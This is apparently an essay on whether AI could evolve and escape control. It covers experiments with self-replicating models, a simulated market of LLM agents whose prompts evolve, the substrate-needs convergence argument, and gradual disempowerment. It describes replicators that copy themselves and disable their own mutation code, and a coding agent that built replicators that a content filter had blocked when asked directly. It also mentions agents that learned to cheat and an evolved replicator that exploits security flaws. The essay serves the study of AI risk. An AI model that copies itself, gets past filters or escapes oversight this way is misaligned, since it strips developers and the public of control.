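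| How the model reproduces | What its offspring inherit | What makes them differ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| It copies its weight file | The exact weights | Nothing | Copies but can't evolve |
| It writes out a program that trains a new model | The text of the program | Errors in writing the text | Evolves, in tiny models |
| It copies its weights with random changes | The changed weights | The random changes | Dies out, stops changing or improves slightly |
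| It teaches a new model from its own output | The text, and part of its knowledge | Errors in writing the text | Passes on the text well but the knowledge poorly |
| It copies its weights and trains the copy further | The weights and a training text | Changes to the training text | Not tested |

A small model with about 1.2 million weights has learned only one text, a program of 1,791 bytes. It reproduces by writing out this program when given the prompt "Let there be life!" A sandbox, a sealed environment with no network access, runs the program, which builds a new model and trains it to repeat the same text. The sandbox then gives the new model the same prompt. The sandbox also stops programs from reading one another's folders, so no offspring can copy its parent's file.

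Hintze followed one lineage for three generations and sampled 20 offspring from each model. Of these, 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies. The other 17 had errors that stopped them from reproducing. One program saved its new model as "ox.tering.model" instead of "offspring.model", so the sandbox couldn't find it. If errors occur independently, 43 exact copies out of 60 corresponds to about one wrong byte in 5,400, a much higher error rate than in DNA copying.

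Errors that did no harm passed to the next generation. Hintze added 1,027 bytes of comments, which the computer copies but doesn't run. In one offspring, the word "ever" had become "evs.", and all 20 of its offspring had the same error. So did all 20 offspring of one of those.

Selection could then improve the models. Hintze gave each of 100 deliberately poor copiers a fixed amount of computing. In 16 generations, the share of exact copies among their offspring rose from 5.5% to 92%, mostly because of two mutations that happened to improve training. When Hintze rewarded speed alone, a mutant that was fast because it barely trained its offspring took over. Those offspring couldn't reproduce, so the population died out one generation later.

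Features that didn't affect reproduction decayed. In one lineage, the text included 100 facts of this kind, such as the capital of France. After 300 steps, 26 of the lines stating these facts contained errors, and the model could answer only 84 of 100 questions about them. Copying errors would probably erode good behaviour too if it didn't affect how well a model reproduced and nothing corrected the errors.

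Hintze then gave nine leading AI models a description of the sandbox and asked each to write a replicator. Five succeeded, and so did two open-weight models with about 30 billion weights, Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B. None of the 18 models that Hintze ran locally succeeded. Claude Opus 5.5, working as a coding agent, had written Hintze's own replicators, but its provider's content filter blocked the direct request.

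Large models can't yet reproduce in this way, because a large model can't write out everything it knows as one text. Hintze instead had a parent model, Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion weights, teach a new one. The new model learned from 2 billion tokens of its parent's output, which takes about two days on a powerful rented chip. It copied the replicating text almost perfectly but recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on standard tests. Better copies would take 10 to 16 days each, so a population of 100 would take one consumer graphics card about four and a half years. The smallest model that wrote a replicator is 45 times larger than Qwen3-0.6B.

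### Copying without any errors

Copying a weight file takes far less computing, and AI agents have copied themselves in tests. But every copy is identical, so there is no variation for selection to act on. Hintze therefore built tiny models that copied their own weights with small random changes, and selected them for skill at a simple game. Their average performance rose from 50% to at most about 60%, because most changes that had any effect damaged the copying code.

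At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out, but 12 stopped mutating. Nearly all the models in these populations had come to write a "#" in the middle of the line of code that makes the random changes, and Python ignores everything on a line after that sign. For 20 generations, no offspring's weights differed from its parent's.

No organism can eliminate copying errors. Natural selection tends to lower mutation rates in organisms too, because most mutations that have an effect are harmful. But more accurate copying takes a cell more time and energy, and once errors are rare, the benefit of reducing them further is too small to outweigh chance. A computer can make an exact copy of a file using very little time or energy.

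The advantage of exact copying can be large. In Hintze's first lineage, about 28% of offspring failed because of copying errors. An otherwise identical lineage that started at the same size and never made errors would be about 28 times as large after ten generations. *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* (Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2008) reports the same kind of advantage in Avida. Programs adapted best over the long run with about 4.6 mutations per generation. But when these programs competed with identical ones that never mutated, the exact copiers drove them extinct within 40 generations in all 50 runs, even though the exact copiers could never improve.

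But exact copying doesn't always win. Clune and colleagues also ran 250 contests in a simpler world, where a much better design was only a few mutations away. The mutating programs won 238 and the exact copiers won 2. Whether a lineage stops evolving therefore depends on how soon mutation is likely to produce something better.

This result is partly reassuring about rogue AI. Repeated attempts to delete unauthorised copies favour evasive variants only if the copies differ. If they are all exact, a method that removed one would probably work on the rest. But a capable model could deliberately rewrite itself, or someone who obtained it could modify it. If the model had goals, it would have a reason to copy itself exactly, according to Bostrom's argument about goal preservation, so it might keep the same dangerous aims indefinitely.

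### A market for arithmetic

Exact copies of a model can behave differently if they have different instructions. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) used this in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* to provide some evidence on the dispute between Boudry and Müller's team over how soon AI might evolve dangerously. Each simulated market had 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. In each of 25 rounds, the agents had to multiply and subtract five-digit numbers.

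Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. In one kind of market it lost 500 for a wrong answer, and in another it lost one unit for every token it produced. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a copy of one of the five most profitable agents, after Claude had rewritten the copy's prompt "with variation". The agents had no memory and never learned the rules or their results, so they couldn't plan a strategy.

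At the start, agents answered 37% of questions correctly and used about 310 tokens. At that level, they would lose about 210 units a round in either market and go bankrupt after about five rounds. To break even, an agent had to answer 80% of questions correctly in the market with fines, or use only 100 tokens in the market with charges. In a third condition, the researchers replaced two agents at random each round to see the effect of rewriting without selection. They ran each condition ten times.

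| | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Agents in the market with charges ended up with prompts that included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". They stopped working through the sums and usually got them wrong. The market neither rewarded nor penalized accuracy, but this model needs to write out its working to get sums right, so saving tokens led to errors. In 8 of the 10 runs, every surviving agent descended from a single founder.

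The rise in accuracy under fines is harder to interpret because accuracy also rose under random replacement, though not by a statistically significant amount. So Claude may tend to write more careful prompts whatever the market rewards. The fall in accuracy under charges went against that tendency, which makes it better evidence of selection.

### From the sandbox to the market outside

Deployed AI agents resemble Pilgrim's in that companies pay for their tokens, drop prompts that lose money and copy ones that work. The experiment suggests that this selection can unintentionally make agents worse where nobody checks their answers. Where customers do check, their complaints act like the fines. But a firm that saw its agents' accuracy fall to 10% would rewrite the prompt, whereas the researchers let the process run.

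The experiments also suggest which parts of deployed systems could evolve through small random changes. Code is a poor candidate, as Ray expected, because nearly any change breaks it. Ordinary language can change much more and still work. Over 15,000 turns in the simulated markets, every agent submitted an answer, however its prompt had changed. Agents' instructions, notes and memory files can therefore vary without breaking the agent. Anyone can copy them instantly, and changing them doesn't require access to the weights.

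We can learn much less about deployed software from the takeovers in the soups. Each program there could write over any partner it met, whereas operating systems normally stop programs from writing to one another's memory. An escaped agent would have to break into other computers or rent them. The thieves' failure may not carry over to deployed software either, because it depended on a rule that made programs with more energy run faster. A stolen password, unlike stolen energy, still works for its owner, so a thief who copies one needn't waste anything.

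Hintze thinks the nearest danger is a very small model that evolves to do one harmful thing. One of Hintze's lineages took 107 steps, or an hour and a quarter on a single graphics chip, to evolve a perfect solution to a game of catching and avoiding falling blocks. Its mutations mostly changed the part of the text that played the game, so they rarely damaged the part that did the copying. Hintze thinks a similar replicator that evolves to exploit a security flaw is within reach. It would need a way to run on its victims' computers and enough computing power there to train each offspring, which might make it easier to detect than an ordinary virus.

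## Would machines' physical needs drive out biological life?

People built, powered and repaired the computers that ran every program in those experiments. The philosopher Forrest Landry argues that if machines took over that work, they would kill everything alive within a few centuries, however kind their initial goals, because the conditions that suit machines don't suit living things. Landry and Remmelt Ellen call this argument substrate-needs convergence. Ellen, who organises research projects on AI safety and calls Landry a mentor, has spent years putting it into plainer language.

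The argument is about "self-sufficient learning machinery", Ellen's term for mines, chemical plants, chip factories and power stations that run, repair and replace themselves without people, and keep learning as they do so. No such machinery exists. Ellen imagines it as a population of parts rather than one mind with one plan. The parts range from pieces of code to whole factories, and some last longer and leave more copies than others.

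### Nine steps and a thousand factories

In *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, Will Petillo sets out the argument in nine steps, which Ellen helped to check. Petillo tries only to show that the argument is plausible and takes no position on whether it is true.

1. No system, however intelligent, can observe, model and control everything around it.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself will therefore have effects that it didn't foresee.
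3. Among those effects, some new parts will turn out to promote growth more than the system intended.
4. Selection favours parts that promote growth over parts that serve the original goals.
5. Holding all the parts to the original goals would take more control than any system could have.
6. Parts that serve their own needs best will gradually replace the rest.
7. Machines and living things need incompatible physical conditions.
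8. Self-sustaining machines would outcompete living things.
9. The machines would therefore end up destroying all biological life as a side effect, whatever goals their builders gave them.

Suppose that machines run 1,000 chip factories and have instructions to keep the rivers clean. A software update at one factory accidentally makes its filter pumps run less often. This saves electricity, so the factory can build new factories 2% a year faster than the others can, and the new factories inherit its software. If nobody intervenes, factories with the faulty software will outnumber the clean ones after about 350 years, even though none of the machines had the goal of polluting the rivers.

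Petillo lists other sources of variation besides software faults: cosmic rays that flip a bit, code that the system learns from its surroundings, changes to the hardware and new connections between existing parts. New connections matter because they can give an old part a new function. Ellen gives the example of feathers. Small dinosaurs had hair-like growths on their front legs, which their descendants came to use for gliding and then for flying.

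### Needs without motives

The feathers also show how the argument differs from instrumental convergence. Omohundro's chess robot works out that it can't win games while unplugged, but no dinosaur worked out that flying would be useful. Ellen chooses the word "needs" over "incentives" or "motives" because the parts that spread are the ones whose effects on the world happen to keep them in existence.

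So evidence of good intentions doesn't answer the argument. People who work on alignment usually assume that the most powerful agent in the world would get what it wanted, so the problem is to make it want the right things. Ellen replies that a powerful agent can lose control of its own parts. Toxoplasma, a single-celled parasite, makes infected rats lose their fear of the smell of cats, even though rats are far cleverer than the parasite. When a cat eats the rat, the parasite reproduces inside the cat.

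Ellen points out a flaw in this comparison, and correcting it strengthens the argument. Toxoplasma harms rats, so rats that resist it do better. A part that helped machinery grow would benefit the machinery, which would have no evolutionary reason to resist it. In evolutionary terms, the people holding the machinery back would be the parasites, and their safeguards would resemble an immune system that attacks healthy gut bacteria.

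### Furnaces and room temperature

Chip makers melt silicon at more than 1,400°C and treat it with chemicals that would kill anyone who breathed them. Finished hardware doesn't need oxygen, and moisture damages it. Ellen attributes the difference between what hardware and living things need to chemistry. Solid hardware hardly reacts with anything at ordinary temperatures, so factories can make standard parts that all run the same code. A human body depends on continuous reactions to stay alive, and these fail outside a narrow temperature range.

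Petillo treats this step as uncontroversial, but conditions can be different without being incompatible. A furnace can operate next door to a canteen, and most data centres keep their air at temperatures in which people can work comfortably. The conditions machines need threaten living things only if they spread beyond the factory walls. Letting them spread is often cheaper than containing them, which is why governments have pollution laws.

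Growth alone could also make the planet uninhabitable, even without exotic chemicals. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, and people use about 20 terawatts of energy. If self-sufficient machinery ran on nuclear power, and its energy use started at today's human total and grew by 3% a year, then after about 220 years its waste heat would equal a tenth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. That would be enough to warm the planet by at least 6°C. This supports the seventh step better than the temperature of a furnace does, though it would apply equally to people who used that much energy.

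Landry and Ellen exempt organic systems from their argument. When asked about creatures bred in a laboratory to do the work of advanced AI, Ellen answered that the argument would not apply, or only to a limited extent, because such creatures would need roughly the same air, water and temperature as people. Ellen would still worry about what a population of enslaved workers might do in the long run. The argument would apply in full if the creatures managed to upload their minds onto networked machines.

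For the same reason, Ellen doesn't think people could escape by uploading themselves. An emulated Ana would think like a lawyer, but her computers would have the same needs as any others, and so would the factories that made their replacements. Ellen adds that copies based on imperfect brain scans would no longer be human. Her argument would apply even to perfectly human copies, because it concerns what the hardware needs. It therefore depends more directly on the material than most arguments about substrate and power do.

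### Under 500 years

Landry estimates that selection among the parts of such machinery would destroy ecosystems everywhere in less than 500 years. Organic life took about 3.7 billion years to produce a species that could cause a mass extinction. Ellen gives four reasons why machines would be so much faster.

Machines could reuse software and factories that people had already made, whereas the first cells had to start from nothing. Because hardware is standardised, new code can spread without moving much matter. Machines can make new parts in days or months, while people take decades to grow up. Conditions on Earth today suit people much better than machines, so machines would change the planet more.

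Faster reproduction is a serious reason to expect machines to change the planet quickly. If their parts renewed themselves every month, 500 years would contain 6,000 generations, compared with about 20 human ones. The large gap between present conditions and those machines need is a weaker reason, because it concerns how much machines would change the planet, not how soon. A wider gap would take longer to close, though living things would die long before machines had closed it.

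None of the four reasons yields the number 500, which Ellen reports without a calculation. In the factory example, the time depends almost entirely on how much faster the faulty factories grow.

| How much faster the faulty factories grow | Years until they outnumber the rest |
|---|---|
| 5% a year | 140 |
| 2% a year | 350 |
| 1.4% a year | 500 |
| 0.1% a year | 6,900 |

One critic suspected that the argument relied on infinite time, in which anything possible eventually happens. Petillo replied that it does not, and Ellen puts the relevant period at decades to centuries. But nobody has measured the advantage a harmful part would have, and if it were too small to matter for thousands of years, the threat would be very different.

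### More control than anyone could have

Ellen, Petillo and several of their critics agree that the argument depends on the fifth step. If machinery can hold its parts to their original goals, harmful parts never take over, so their needs don't matter.

In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 181*, Landry defends the step with Rice's theorem. Under the theorem, no single procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Landry compares an AI to a message from aliens that might be a kind of virus. Landry argues that no general method could tell us beforehand whether the message was safe to read, and that no method could tell us whether an AI was safe either.

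Landry adds that controlling a system requires knowing its inputs, modeling its inner workings, predicting its outputs, comparing them with a standard of safety and preventing the unsafe ones. Landry says that nobody can do any of these every time, and that failing at one is enough to make safety impossible.

Rice's theorem applies to procedures that have to judge every possible program, but engineers can refuse to run programs they can't judge. Landry replies that the theorem still applies to a learning machine, because nobody can predict what it will learn. But a designer can limit what a machine does without knowing what it has learned. For example, a lift's brakes will hold it when the cable snaps, whatever the lift's software is doing.

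Landry's list also relies too heavily on the word "always". Nobody can always know everything about the inputs to a lift either. Ellen asks the more careful question of whether the control that is possible exceeds the control that is necessary. To answer it, we need to know how much control is necessary, which an impossibility theorem about perfect control doesn't establish.

In the factory example, inspectors can eliminate the dirty factories even if they miss most of them each year. Suppose that each year the dirty factories grow 2% faster than the others, but inspectors find and close 3% of them. Their share of the total then shrinks, and eventually they disappear.

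Ellen makes a good point in reply, which is that inspection removes the variants inspectors can detect, so harmful variants they can't detect will grow in their place. But if a factory poisons a river, inspectors who miss the problem at the factory can still find it by testing the water. Harm to living things is hard to conceal from anyone who monitors them. The serious exceptions are harms that appear late. Asbestos, for example, typically causes cancer decades after people breathe it in.

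Petillo offers a more intuitive defence of the fifth step, suggesting that the world as a whole may be more like three bodies orbiting one another than like a gas. The molecules of a gas move chaotically, but their movements average out, so a physicist can predict the pressure. With three orbiting bodies, tiny errors in measuring their positions grow until the forecast is worthless.

It may well be unpredictable, but people can control things they can't forecast. The James Webb Space Telescope follows a path that depends on the gravity of the Sun and the Earth, and small errors in that path grow until the telescope drifts away. Its engineers fire its thrusters briefly about every three weeks to keep it on course. They can't predict its exact path years ahead, but they don't need to. This kind of control works as long as the controller notices errors early and can correct them faster than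 they grow.

Petillo also expresses the fifth step as a formula, y = x^a − x^b. The AI's effect on the world is y, its capability is x, a sets how fast its power to control itself grows with capability, and b sets how fast the number of things it must control grows.

| Capability (x) | Effect if a = 1 and b = 1.5 | Effect if a = 1.5 and b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −4 | +4 |
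| 9 | −18 | +18 |

If b is larger than a, only an AI with a capability below 1 does any good, and Petillo assumes that such an AI would be too weak to prevent a disaster. The formula makes the dispute clear but doesn't help settle it, because the answer depends on which exponent is larger. Ellen thinks b is larger because a more intelligent system has more components, and the number of ways components can interact grows faster than the number of components.

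That is true of interactions, but control doesn't necessarily fall behind. Elephants have many times more cells than people, and so many more chances to develop cancer, yet they die of it less often. They have about 20 copies of a gene that stops damaged cells from multiplying, while people have one. Ellen could answer that elephants evolved this protection because cancer kills elephants, and that machinery would have no such reason to evolve protection for people. That is a fair point about the direction of selection, but elephants still show that a bigger and more complicated system can have better control over its parts.

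### In search of the proof

Petillo summarised the argument but left the proof of the fifth step for elsewhere, so a reader asked for a link. Ellen did not give one, but asked whether the reader would recognise "a bunch of squiggles on a whiteboard" as a proof, and said that impossibility results often require unfamiliar language and a lot of patience. Elsewhere, Ellen has denied ever claiming that a mathematical proof exists. Ellen says that Landry has worked through the reasoning in a formal notation that isn't mathematical, and that the two of them now avoid the word "proof" because it misled people. Petillo, who has explained the argument more clearly than anyone else, found the logic behind the fifth step too complex to follow.

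Ellen compares the situation to Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which also needed new methods and upset experts' hopes. But John von Neumann understood Gödel's first theorem almost as soon as he heard of it, and other mathematicians could check the published proof line by line. Landry's reasoning is so difficult that almost nobody can confirm it, though the difficulty is no evidence against it.

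The most promising attempt to fix this involved Anders Sandberg, who wrote the higher estimate of the computing power needed to emulate a brain with Bostrom. Over five conversations with Sandberg, Landry simplified the argument into a toy model, which Sandberg and other mathematicians then tried to formalise. The model is based on "hashiness", meaning how thoroughly a function mixes up its input. One function stands for the AI and another for the system meant to keep it safe. The aim was to find out when the second function could guarantee acceptable outputs from the first.

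Harmful instructions are harder to find when a machine mixes its inputs thoroughly. Suppose a machine accepts 20-bit instructions, and about one in 1,000 leads to a harmful output. If the machine hardly mixes its inputs, the harmful instructions might all begin with ten 1s, and a monitor could catch them by reading those ten bits. If it mixes them thoroughly, the harmful instructions are scattered without any pattern among about a million others, and the monitor has to run the machine on every instruction to find them all. With 256-bit instructions, there are about 10^77 to try, so the monitor would never finish.

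A monitor could avoid this by testing only the instruction the machine is about to carry out, which just doubles the computing needed. The method works for a program but not for the outside world, because nobody can simulate the whole world to see what a new factory will do to it. The model therefore reflects a real part of Landry's worry.

But the world can't be as thoroughly mixed as the worst case in the model. To build chip factories, machines would have to predict the results of millions of precise actions, which they could not do if small changes had unrecognisable effects. Machines that controlled their surroundings well enough to make chips would probably also notice that they were using up the oxygen.

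In late 2023 Ellen planned for Sandberg, Landry and several mathematicians to draft at least one paper by April 2024. About a year later, Petillo was still describing the proof as something someone else was working on, and no finished version of the model seems to have appeared since. Even if finished, the model would have covered only the claim that control would fail. Ellen left for later work the claim that the machinery would then drift towards conditions that kill everything.

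### A checksum for a file but not for a river

Ordinary computers already prevent some kinds of change almost perfectly. A checksum is a short number that a computer calculates from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the number. A 256-bit checksum has about 10^77 possible values, so a randomly corrupted copy has roughly one chance in 10^77 of having the same checksum as the original and going unnoticed. If a trillion computers each received a corrupted copy every billionth of a second for ten billion years, the chance that even one copy would go undetected is about 3 in 10^39.

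Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* applies this to goals. An AI could store instructions, such as to keep a ban on certain weapons or to make future decisions democratically, and digital error correction would make errors in the stored instructions extremely unlikely. One of Ellen's critics adds that copies of an AI could keep checking one another's software and switch off any copy that had changed. If no changes survive, natural selection stops, as it did for Hintze's models that had stopped mutating.

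Ellen accepts that this works for bits but argues that the dangerous changes are of other kinds. A checksum can only show that a file is the same as it was. Learning is supposed to change a system, so there is no correct original to compare it with, and there is no checksum for the combined effect of a hundred factories on a river. Checks can also share blind spots. Landry cites the Boeing aircraft that lost a panel in flight in 2024 because workers had not put back the bolts that held it, and none of the inspections caught the mistake.

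This reply is correct about learned behaviour. Vaid's agents had fixed weights, so a checksum would have detected no change, but most of them still started cheating after they saw a teammate get away with it. *GenCtrl* (2026), which applies control theory to models that generate text and images, also found that people's control over such models is fragile and depends heavily on the model, the task and the prompt.

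Lasting control may still be possible. *GenCtrl* presents a method for estimating, with statistical guarantees, which outputs a given control technique can get a model to produce. Developers could use these estimates to reject a model or task over which they had too little control.

Designers could also combine systems that learn with systems that do not. Suppose each factory has a learning AI, and a frozen AI protected by a checksum judges what the learners do. Every month the frozen AI resets the learners to their original state and lets them keep only the notes it has approved. A bad habit that a learner picked up in March would have to get past the frozen AI to last into April. This might work because the cheating among Vaid's agents mostly disappeared when a new agent took over.

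The notes are the weak point of this design. Pilgrim's agents all ran on the same model, but their behaviour still evolved because the instructions changed from one agent to the next. The frozen judge would also grow out of date. If it was trained before a polluting chemical was invented, it might approve notes on how to use that chemical. Ellen is right that no safeguard can anticipate everything a learning system will discover. Someone would have to update the judge from time to time, and each update could introduce errors.

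Adding more safeguards helps less than it seems to. Suppose that 100 safeguards each miss one error in ten. If they fail independently, only one error in 10^100 gets past all of them. But if one error in a million is of a kind that none of them can detect, about one in a million will get through, and a thousand more safeguards of the same kinds won't change that. This is the best version of Ellen's point, and it supports the claim that very small failure rates at the level of bits are little evidence of failure rates in the world. It doesn't show that failures must pile up until everyone is dead, because people can find and repair many failures after they happen.

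In one real case, chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons around 1930 as a safe alternative to poisonous refrigerator coolants. Other chemists did not realise until 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light, and governments agreed to limit them in 1987. Nobody foresaw the effect for over forty years, which supports Petillo's second step. But scientists discovered the problem by measuring and reasoning about the atmosphere, and the ozone layer is now recovering.

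Slow changes are even easier to detect. Oxygen makes up about 209,500 of every million molecules of dry air, and that number falls by about four a year, mainly because people burn fuel. At that rate, losing a quarter of the oxygen would take about 13,000 years. Machinery that used oxygen 100 times as fast would take about 130 years, which would give its frozen judges, or any remaining people, a long time to notice the decline in the measurements.

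### Changing material or leaving the planet

Some critics accept that machines' needs would be dangerous but think a well-meaning AI that understood and believed Landry's argument could avoid the danger by moving its own thinking onto biological material. Ellen replies that an AI built like a living body at every level, from proteins to cells, would no longer be artificial and would lose many of its abilities, while one made of standard parts would still have a machine's needs.

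The reply is partly a matter of definition, and it amounts to a concession on the practical point. If an AI could choose a material safe for living things and accept being less capable, the outcome Landry calls inevitable would depend on its choice. It might even settle for silicon machinery designed to run at room temperature and emit nothing poisonous.

An AI that found no safe design could also shut itself down. Petillo thinks this would be easy for a system still in a laboratory, but might be impossible for one that already ran factories all over the world. The parts hardest to switch off would be the ones left running, so the attempt could speed up the process it was meant to stop. Landry doubts that an AI would want to shut down if it had any goal besides caring for people.

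Another suggestion is that the machines could leave Earth, since the Moon and the asteroids have metals, sunlight and no life to poison. Ellen compares this to expecting an invasive species in Australia to move to another island. Some machines might go, but leaving takes a lot of resources, so the ones that stayed would multiply faster. Ellen concludes that restraint would have to be almost universal, because even a few machines that stayed behind could eventually kill everyone.

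The comparison with invasive species shows why that conclusion doesn't follow. The Canadian province of Alberta has had no established rat population since the 1950s. Some rats cross the border every year, but people patrol it and kill the ones they find. Machines that wanted to protect the Earth could treat stray factories in the same way. The plan depends on the patrols not changing sides, which is less of a worry in Alberta because the patrols and the rats are different species. Ellen would say that machine patrols were part of the same evolving population as the factories, which makes this the dispute over the fifth step again.

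### Sacred cows and cancer

A critic of Ellen's suggested that machines might keep a lasting rule against harming living things, as most Hindus have refused to eat cattle for thousands of years although beef is nutritious. Ellen answers that cattle are useful to people, for example as a source of milk, and need almost the same conditions as people. Ellen also objects that Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, a short time in human evolution.

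However, 4,000 years is eight times as long as Landry thinks machines would need to end all life. Ellen's argument looks stronger if we count generations. About 160 human generations have lived in that time, and machinery that renewed its parts every month would get through as many in 13 years. The critic could reply that people pass on the rule by teaching, which is imperfect, whereas machines could store it in a file with a checksum. We can't learn much from either comparison about how long a machine's restraint would last, because we can't tell from the cows whether learned behaviour would wear the rule away.

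Ellen argues that even a single worldwide system with no outside competitors could evolve, because competition can take place inside a system. Cancer cells multiply within one body, and some stretches of DNA copy themselves within a genome without benefiting the organism. A system complex enough to run the world's industry would contain a great many parts that could multiply in the same way.

Most human cells don't turn cancerous, the immune system destroys many that do, and doctors treat some of the rest. If all of these defences fail, the patient dies, but the cancer almost never spreads to anyone else. A researcher who takes Ellen's argument seriously has pointed out that a single worldwide machine would lack this last protection, so its other defences would have to succeed every time. Several separate machines would contain the damage better, but they would compete with one another, and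 selection would act on them directly.

This is a real dilemma, but it weakens another part of Ellen's case. Ellen expects evolution to remove the safeguards that protect people, because they slow the machinery's growth. That would happen if machinery with safeguards competed against machinery without them, but a single system has no rival that could outgrow it. A harmful part would have to defeat the safeguards from inside, as a tumour does, before anyone or anything removed it.

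### Does the argument prove too much?

Landry's reasoning, if sound, might seem to show that people will inevitably destroy the living world even without AI, since human industry also has effects that nobody foresees, and firms that dump their waste in rivers can undersell firms that clean it up. Petillo answers that people can't live without the living world, so they suffer when they damage it and have a lasting reason to stop. Machinery that needed neither food nor breathable air would have no such reason.

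Ellen makes the same point about chip factories. Their owners can't let them become too poisonous, because people work in them, and other people live near the mines and power stations that supply them. If too many workers fell ill, the rest would leave. This pressure works even if nobody understands every danger, but only as long as there are workers.

People look after the soil because they need it, but dependence explains only part of how they treat other species. The first settlers in New Zealand relied on the moa, a giant bird, for meat, yet they wiped it out within about two centuries. People today could easily live without tigers, but they spend large sums to protect them because they value them. An AI that valued living things would have the same kind of reason to protect them, though the critics and Ellen disagree about whether that reason would last.

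*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) extends the worry to people. It considers the possibility that general intelligence is bad for the survival of any species that has it, because intelligent beings can change their surroundings faster than they can predict the results. If so, even a well-aligned superintelligence might bring about its own end and ours. This argument resembles Petillo's first two steps, but it applies to intelligent beings whatever they are made of. If it is right, Landry is wrong to treat artificial material as the source of the danger. The evidence for it is thin, because humans are the only species we know of with general intelligence in the full sense, and we have not gone extinct.

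Landry's conclusion would follow only for machinery that could replace all of its parts without people. Petillo considers whether a well-meaning AI could avoid the problem by never automating certain jobs, so that it would always need human workers. Petillo's objection is that somebody else would then build an AI without this restriction, making the restricted one irrelevant. That problem comes from competition between developers, which governments can regulate, and not from a law of nature. A rule that people must keep doing some of the essential work in advanced chip factories would be unusually easy to enforce, because there are very few of these factories, each costs billions of dollars, and an inspector could see who was working there.

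## Do organisations show that structure matters more than material?

No worker in an advanced chip factory could make one of its chips alone, but together the staff make millions. TSMC, the largest maker of such chips, kept growing after its founder, Morris Chang, retired in 2018. A company or a state consists only of people, their agreements and their property, yet it can do far more than any of its members and can outlive all of them. This is a good objection to the claim that substrate matters. The staff of a rich company and the staff of a bankrupt one are made of the same material, so something else must explain the difference, and an obvious candidate is how each company organises its staff.

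### Three directors and a factory

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in a 2011 book that some organised groups are agents in their own right. A puzzle about voting helps explain why. Suppose a company's three directors agree that it should open a factory only if there is enough demand and the site is safe.

| | Is there enough demand? | Is the site safe? | Should the factory open? |
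|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company adopts the majority's answer to every question, it breaks its own rule, because it accepts both reasons for opening the factory and then refuses to open it. It can avoid this by voting only on the two reasons and acting on the result, but it will then open a factory that two of its three directors oppose. An outsider has to know the company's procedures as well as its directors' opinions to predict what it will do.

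In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) argues that groups of this kind can bear responsibility beyond that of their members. If a refinery explodes because hundreds of employees each made a small, forgivable mistake, no employee may deserve much blame, but the company can still owe the victims compensation.

In 2021 List compared group agents with AI. The comparison is natural because people create and shape corporations too, as the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* points out. An AI agent can leave the same kind of gap as the refinery, where no person seems fully responsible for the harm. According to *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, he thinks regulators should allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its designers have made it moral or somebody has agreed to accept liability. The reply argues that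 the first condition is too demanding, because it is technically difficult to meet and there are other ways to check an AI's quality. It adds that a liability agreement with a company fills the gap only if there are already good reasons to hold companies responsible.

Not everyone accepts that groups are agents. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) contrasts List and Pettit's view with one based on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's work, which starts from individuals who align their intentions with one another. This dispute matters for blame but not much for power, because a company that evicts its tenants affects them the same way whether it is one agent or two hundred well-coordinated employees.

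Group agency shows that minimal agency need not come from a single brain. However, every organisation so far has relied on human brains, so comparing organisations can show that structure matters but not whether material does.

Organisations have also changed when part of their material changed. In the early nineteenth century a letter from London took months to reach India by sail, so officials there made most decisions themselves. After engineers completed a telegraph cable in 1870, a message took hours, and ministers in London could interfere much more. The empire still relied on human officials, but the copper wire had shifted power among them.

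### Institutions that can't do without people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give another reason to think that the material of organisations has mattered, which is that people can go on strike. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, though not automatically. People steer these systems on purpose when they vote or choose what to buy, and they also influence them because the systems can't work without people.

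Kulveit and colleagues attribute much of the growth of public education and political rights to states' need for workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumers account for around 70% of spending, so the economy is mostly people making things for other people.

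Rentier states give some idea of what happens when this need weakens. A government that lives on oil revenue doesn't need much tax from its citizens and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Kulveit and colleagues expect machines that replace workers to have a similar effect almost everywhere. Nobody would have to plan it, and no AI system would have to seek power. As in Hendrycks's story, competition would push companies to stop insisting on human decisions, and rivalry with other governments would push governments to do the same.

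Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. As an example of the relative kind, suppose a country's income is 100, of which workers receive 60. Machines then raise its income to 1,000, but the workers' share falls to a tenth. Workers now receive 100, two thirds more than before, so they may well feel richer. But if wages reflect what workers contribute, a general strike that once cost the country 60% of its income would now cost 10%. In absolute disempowerment, machines also compete with people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

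Taxing the machines and giving everyone an income would prevent that kind of poverty. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would move the problem from the economy to the state, since citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Similarly, they argue that an ideology that ruined its believers used to die out with them, but could survive their ruin if machines could write, spread and believe it.

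Two historical cases complicate the argument. Plantation owners depended on enslaved workers for nearly everything, yet those workers had no votes and almost no rights. Being needed protects people only if they can refuse to work, which depends on laws, weapons and organisation. Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil in 1969, and it remained a democracy. This suggests that institutions can keep serving people after they come to need them less. But Norway also kept taxing its citizens heavily, so it is not a pure test.

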